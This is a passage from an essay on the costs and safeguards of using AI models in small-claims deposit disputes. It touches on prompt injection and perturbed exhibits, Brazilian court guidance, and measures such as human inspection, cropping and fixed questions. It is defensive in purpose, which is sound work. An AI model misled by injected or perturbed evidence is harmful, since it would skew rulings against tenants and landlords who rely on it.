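Looking at the original won't always settle the matter. In a British deposit dispute, the landlord has to justify any deduction. If neither the photo nor the inventory shows when the stain appeared, he should lose that point, however confidently the model's answer is worded.

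Some Brazilian courts have issued guidance. CIJMG (2026), an advisory center for the courts of Minas Gerais, considers judges' caution and constant human control the most effective barrier to manipulation. In July 2026, the state court of Acre endorsed that guidance and a security protocol for protecting legal work against prompt injection (Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Acre, *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026*, 2026).

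### What £600 can pay for

A service that handles many disputes can automate the saving, hashing and logging at little cost per case. Human inspection costs more, but not much more if the trigger is narrow. If the service handles 10,000 disputes a year, a fifth of them depend on a lost detail, and each check takes five minutes, the checks take about 167 hours a year.

Giving the parties time to object causes delay. In England, most money claims of up to £10,000 now go first to a free one-hour telephone appointment with a mediator, who speaks to each side separately. An hour is too short to exchange and discuss working copies, so the mediation service would have to collect objections beforehand. It would also have to mark the changes in each copy, because a tenant without a lawyer may not know what to look for in a compressed scan.

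A forensic search for a perturbation is out of proportion to a £600 dispute. English small-claims rules require the court's permission for expert evidence and cap the expert's fee that the winner can recover at £750, which is more than the sum in dispute. In small claims, mediators and courts therefore have to rely on measures that work without detecting an attack, such as cropping, fixed questions and keeping confidential material away from the model.

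When a mediator has only one photo, one page and a 30-second voicemail, the full procedure takes longer than examining the exhibits in person. The mediator could examine them without the model and use it only for the typed statements and the draft settlement.
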